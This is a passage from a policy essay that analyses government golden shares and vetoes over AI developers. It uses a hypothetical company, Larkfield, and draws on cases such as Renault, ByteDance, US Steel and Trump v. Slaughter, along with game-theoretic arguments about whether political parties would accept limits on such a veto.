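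In 2015, the French government spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in Renault temporarily from 15% to almost 20%, which let it block a plan to give every share one vote. It wanted to keep the double votes that a law gave long-term shareholders, including itself. This is good evidence that a minority shareholder with political aims can overrule a board, but it is not evidence of technological decline, and it involved ordinary voting shares, not a golden share.

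Research on state ownership gives R Street some support. *From State to Market* (2001), William Megginson and Jeffry Netter's survey of privatisation studies, concluded that private firms are more efficient and more profitable than comparable state-owned ones. Minority stakes may work differently. *Leviathan as a Minority Shareholder* (2013), by Carlos Inoue, Sergio Lazzarini and Aldo Musacchio, found that minority stakes held by Brazil's national development bank raised companies' returns on assets and helped those short of money to invest more. The benefits shrank when the companies belonged to large business groups, and as Brazil's institutions developed.

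Neither finding applies easily to OpenAI. A 5% public stake would not make it a state-owned company, and the United States has the world's deepest capital markets, so the benefits seen in Brazil would probably be small there. R Street reports that problems at state-owned firms grow with the state's share. On that evidence, a 5% stake should be much less harmful than a 50% stake, yet R Street also argues that minority stakes give governments powerful control "regardless of the equity percentage". Both claims could be true if control depends on the government's other powers, but then the shares are not the main problem.

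### China's special shares

In April 2021, a state-backed firm acquired one of China's special management shares by buying 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which gave it the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, Reuters reported in August 2021. With a 1% holding, the state loses very little if it delays a product, so in this respect the arrangement is more like a golden share than the Intel stake.

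The shares seem to be partly a means of discipline and partly a condition of staying in business. TikTok, which ByteDance created, has said the subsidiary needed the arrangement to get licences for news and information services in China. A company that accepts a state director in return for a licence gains an advantage over unlicensed competitors, while the state gains a seat on its board. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether that director restrains the managers or protects them.

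The Chinese state could punish companies without the shares. Its competition regulator fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion in April 2021, well before the press reported that a state fund had taken 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary. The shares may have given officials a quieter, more permanent way to influence companies after the fines had demonstrated the state's power. The Chinese shares are therefore poor evidence of what a special share would achieve where courts and newspapers are freer and a company can sue its regulator.

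When Mallaby described Lutnick's efforts to find customers for Intel, Patterson said it "sounds kind of Chinese". Mallaby agreed but thought the American version was messier, because Chinese planners at least publish what they are trying to do.

### Capture without shares

Defenders of public stakes can reply that private companies capture regulators too. The airlines, truckers and railroads in Stigler's article were mostly private. *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* explains why lobbying works. An industry has far more to gain or lose from a regulatory decision than any member of the public does, so it spends money to influence the decision while the public fails to organise. AI developers already help write the rules that will apply to them. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics overlook the civic benefits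 of government stakes.

A stake would add to the lobbying, though the reply is right that refusing one would not keep the state independent. Larkfield's lobbyists could already tell an official that a delay would cost the company money. If the state held a stake, they could add that the delay would cost taxpayers money, which is a more respectable reason to give in. Public owners could in principle use their votes to demand safer conduct, but the federal government has mostly given up those votes in its recent deals.

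A golden share without economic value would deny lobbyists that argument, but it would create a different weakness by shutting other interested parties out of decisions. Stigler noticed that public procedures limit what an industry's strongest firms can get. Small refiners received oil quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Communities that would lose a railway line could object at hearings. Under Larkfield's charter, the only parties to a decision are the company and the president. A start-up that feared a favour to Larkfield would have no hearing to attend, and might not know that Larkfield had asked for the favour.

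## What happens to a veto when the government changes

A golden share with no expiry date will eventually pass to opponents of the president who created it. That prospect could protect against abuse, because a president who expects rivals to inherit a power has a reason to limit it. But the handover could also increase abuse, if each new president uses the veto against the last one's allies and adds new demands.

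### One takeover, two presidents

Nippon Steel's bid for US Steel shows how much a decision can depend on who is in office. Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Donald Trump all opposed the deal during the 2024 campaign. Biden blocked it on 3 January 2025, with less than three weeks left as president, but his order expressly let his successors revisit the decision. According to *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, the companies then sued, and Japan's prime minister and, in private, Republicans in Congress lobbied Trump. Trump ordered a new review in April and approved the takeover in June, with the golden share attached.

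The buyer, the target and the law were the same under Biden and Trump. Trump could argue that he had won better terms, including the veto itself. But the officials who reviewed the deal under Biden had also considered conditions, and had failed to agree on them. Biden blocked the deal under a statute, so a new president can reverse how a statutory power is used as easily as how a golden share is used.

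Trump said he was "a little concerned" about who might hold this power. He seems to have meant his successors, and Bernard (2025), in *Trump says US government to control 51% share in USS*, adds the word "someday" to the quotation to make that clear. The charter's personal clause would suit someone with that concern, but nobody has shown that the companies and officials wrote it that way for this reason.

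### Limits as insurance

The legal scholar J. Mark Ramseyer argued in 1994 that a governing party leaves judges independent if it expects elections to continue and thinks it may lose them. Otherwise it prefers judges it can control. Ginsburg (2002), in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, calls this insurance, because the party gives up some freedom in office so that judges will protect it when its rivals govern.

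The same reasoning can apply to a veto over AI developers. Suppose that an unlimited veto benefits the party in office by 1 and harms the other party by 1.5. A party with a 50% chance of holding office expects to gain 0.5 from an unlimited veto and lose 0.75, so it prefers limits. A party with a 90% chance expects to gain 0.9 and lose only 0.15, so it does not. At 60%, the expected gain and loss are both 0.6.

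The harm a party would suffer from losing matters as much as its chance of losing, and *Replication Data for The Demand for Insurance* (Epperly and Zeng, 2024) builds this into the theory. If rivals could use the veto to do damage worth 10 instead of 1.5, even a party with a 90% chance of winning would want limits, because its expected loss of 1 would exceed its expected gain of 0.9.

Some evidence supports the theory, though it comes from courts. Ginsburg compared 18 countries, using data from Eastern Europe, and found that independent and powerful courts went with divided politics, while a dominant party tended to produce weaker ones. In Japan, where the Liberal Democrats governed without interruption from 1955 to 1993, Ramseyer and Rasmusen (2001), in *Why Are Japanese Judges So Conservative in Politically Charged Cases?*, followed the careers of about 400 judges and found that those who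 deferred to the party in sensitive disputes got better posts. The party's defeat in 1993 came as a surprise, which shows that a party acts on its own estimate of its chances of losing office, and that this estimate can be wrong. Even autocrats tolerate independent courts more readily when they see a higher risk of losing office, according to Davis (2025), in *The ‘Case’ for Independent Courts*.

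Even without written limits, each party might also leave the veto alone as long as the other does. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) uses a model of repeated elections to show that uncertainty about who will win makes this kind of cooperation easier. In the model, when one party is very likely to win, only the weaker one tries to protect its policies from interference.

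An informal truce over AI would probably be fragile, given the numbers above. If both parties abuse the veto whenever they hold it, and each has a 50% chance of holding office, each loses 0.25 per term on average. A president who breaks the truce gains 1 immediately. Breaking it is therefore a net loss only for someone who cares about more than four later terms, or 16 years. Parties may think that far ahead, but a president can serve only two terms.

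### If the veto helps its holder win

So far the chance of winning has been fixed, but control of AI might change it. A president could hold back a model that the opposition wanted for its campaign, or consent to a release in exchange for more favourable answers about the administration. Suppose this raises the governing party's chance at the next election from 50% to 70%. The party would then expect to gain 0.7 from an unlimited veto and lose 0.45, so the veto would have removed the party's own reason for limiting it.

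This may not last if the advantage goes to whichever party holds the veto. The party now in government then has a 70% chance of winning the first election but only a 58% chance of winning the second, because it might lose the first and face the same disadvantage itself. Since 58% is just below the break-even point, a party that looked two elections ahead would again prefer limits for that later term. But if the veto holder had a 95% chance of winning each election, the party now in government would still have about a 90% chance of winning the second.

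Today it is hard to imagine AI making governments much harder to remove. The governing parties of Poland and Hungary both lost elections despite their influence over much of the press, and a veto over new releases would still leave the opposition with every model already on sale. But if AI did have that effect, the governing party would lose interest in limiting the veto at the time the opposition most wanted limits. Losing office would also do a party more harm, which might be enough to make a nervous government accept limits, but might equally make it more determined never to lose.

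### What changing demands cost a developer

Suppose one president wants Larkfield's model to help the police with few restrictions, and the next will approve a release only if the model refuses most surveillance work. Retraining and retesting the model takes three months, and each month off the market costs Larkfield $1 billion. If there is a 50% chance that the presidency will change parties, Larkfield faces an expected loss of $1.5 billion.

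The company could avoid most of that by preparing a second version in advance. A second version that cost $500 million would be worth the money. But a company with both versions ready can no longer argue that a president's demand is impractical, which makes it easier for whoever wins the presidency to get the company to comply.

Other problems are harder to avoid. Hospitals and armies that want ten-year contracts need to know what the model will be allowed to do after the next election, and Larkfield cannot tell them. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump's US Steel-Nippon Golden Share Complicates Labor Relations*, a lawyer for employers similarly doubted that US Steel's managers could reach a binding agreement in pay talks if the government might veto it, though the company and the union have since reached a tentative one. The government's demands can also change without an election, as they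 did in June 2026, when it restricted Anthropic's models and relented 18 days later.

A developer can hedge by courting both parties. If a release is worth $10 billion, cutting the risk of refusal by one percentage point is worth $100 million. Before an election that each party has a 50% chance of winning, cutting the risk that one of them would refuse the release by one point is worth $50 million, and Larkfield could justify spending up to that much on each party. It could not give the money to candidates' campaigns, but it could hire lobbyists with friends in each party and fund independent political groups. If one party had a 90% chance of winning, the figures would be $90 million and $10 million, so Larkfield would spend most of the money on the likely winner.

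US Steel and Nippon Steel failed to persuade one administration to allow their takeover deal, then won approval from the next with help from members of the new president's party. The takeover took 18 months from announcement to completion. A steelmaker can survive a delay that long, but Larkfield's model would have been outdated after ten months.

Hedging also weakens a party's reason to limit the veto as insurance against losing office. If Larkfield courts the opposition because the opposition may soon hold the veto, being out of office does less harm to a party. Suppose the loss from being out of office falls from 1.5 to 0.9. A party with a 50% chance of holding office now expects to gain 0.5 from an unlimited veto and lose 0.45, so it would rather keep the veto unlimited. Both parties could then be content with an arrangement that is bad for the public.

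### Could someone independent hold the veto?

Congress might try to stop these swings by giving the veto to a commission whose members the president could not dismiss, but since June 2026 the constitution has left very little room for such a commission.

The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Its five members served seven-year terms, and the law let a president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump fired the two remaining Democrats in March 2025 because they did not fit his priorities, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that the protection was unconstitutional. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to create independent commissions.

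The majority reasoned that the constitution gives executive power to one president, who must therefore be able to fire at will anyone who exercises it. The FTC exercises it by making binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them. A regulator with statutory power to block AI models would do at least one of these things. Under Anthropic's proposal, officials would have to ask a judge for every remedy. The judge would remain independent, but the president could still fire the officials who decide whether to sue.

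A commission that held a golden share could argue that it was only using a shareholder's rights, but this argument would probably fail. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the court said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. A commission that Congress had told to veto dangerous releases seems to fit that description.

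The one clear exception is the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court voted five to four to uphold its governors' protection against removal without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority relied on the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the country's founding generation had kept out of political control. An AI regulator would struggle to claim a similar precedent, because the country had no independent office licensing powerful machines in the 1790s.

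Congress could not simply reserve the final decision for itself either. It once wrote nearly 300 provisions that let it overrule executive decisions without passing a new law, and the Supreme Court rejected that practice in 1983. The *Slaughter* majority distinguished the power to sue from powers of an "investigative and informative nature", so Congress might still create an independent body that could test models, report the results and warn the public, but could not stop a model.

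Voting rules may offer more protection. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a commission to act by a supermajority. Suppose a commission has three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needs four votes to block a model. The president could fire the two opponents, but the remaining three could not block anything until the Senate confirmed replacements. This would protect Larkfield from a vindictive block, but it would also let a president disable the commission when a dangerous model ought to be stopped. If Larkfield instead needed four votes to approve each release, a president could stop every release by leaving seats empty.

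The *Slaughter* majority welcomed presidential control because voters know whom to blame, but voters cannot blame anyone for a refusal they never hear about. The ruling will also make changes of government more abrupt. New presidents who could not dismiss commissioners had to wait for them to resign or finish their terms. A president can now dismiss a commission's majority at once and replace it when the Senate confirms new members, so a developer's regulator may have different priorities within months of an election.

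### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. Trump remains president until January 2029, so any veto stays with his administration, but Democrats will gain the power to investigate its use. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects hearings and subpoenas on AI, which could expose a private threat or an unanswered request for consent. A Democratic Senate can also refuse to confirm the officials who would exercise a veto.

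Restricting golden shares through legislation is harder, because Trump could veto the bill and Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the *Slaughter* majority, expects presidents to veto bills that would take regulatory power away from them.

The insurance theory suggests that both parties might accept limits on the veto that begin when the next president takes office in January 2029, which would take nothing from Trump during his own term. If each party has a 50% chance of winning the presidency in 2028, then over the six years from January 2027 Republicans can expect to hold it for four years, two of them for certain, and Democrats for two. If free use of the veto is worth 1 a year to the party in office and harms the other by 1.5, Republicans expect to gain 4 and lose 3 over those six years, so they would oppose immediate limits.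 But over the four years from January 2029, each party expects to gain 2 and lose 3, so both should prefer the veto to be limited from then on.

A law would suit this bargain better than a clause in a company's charter, which Larkfield and a president could agree to rewrite. Laws are hard to pass in the United States because so many people can block them, and de Figueiredo notes that the same difficulty protects them from repeal. The bargain's weakness is that it leaves the veto unlimited for two more years. If using it in that time raised the Republicans' chance in 2028 to 70%, they would expect to gain 2.8 from an unlimited veto after 2029 and lose only 1.8. Democrats who wanted such a law would have a better chance of getting it in 2027 than just before the election.
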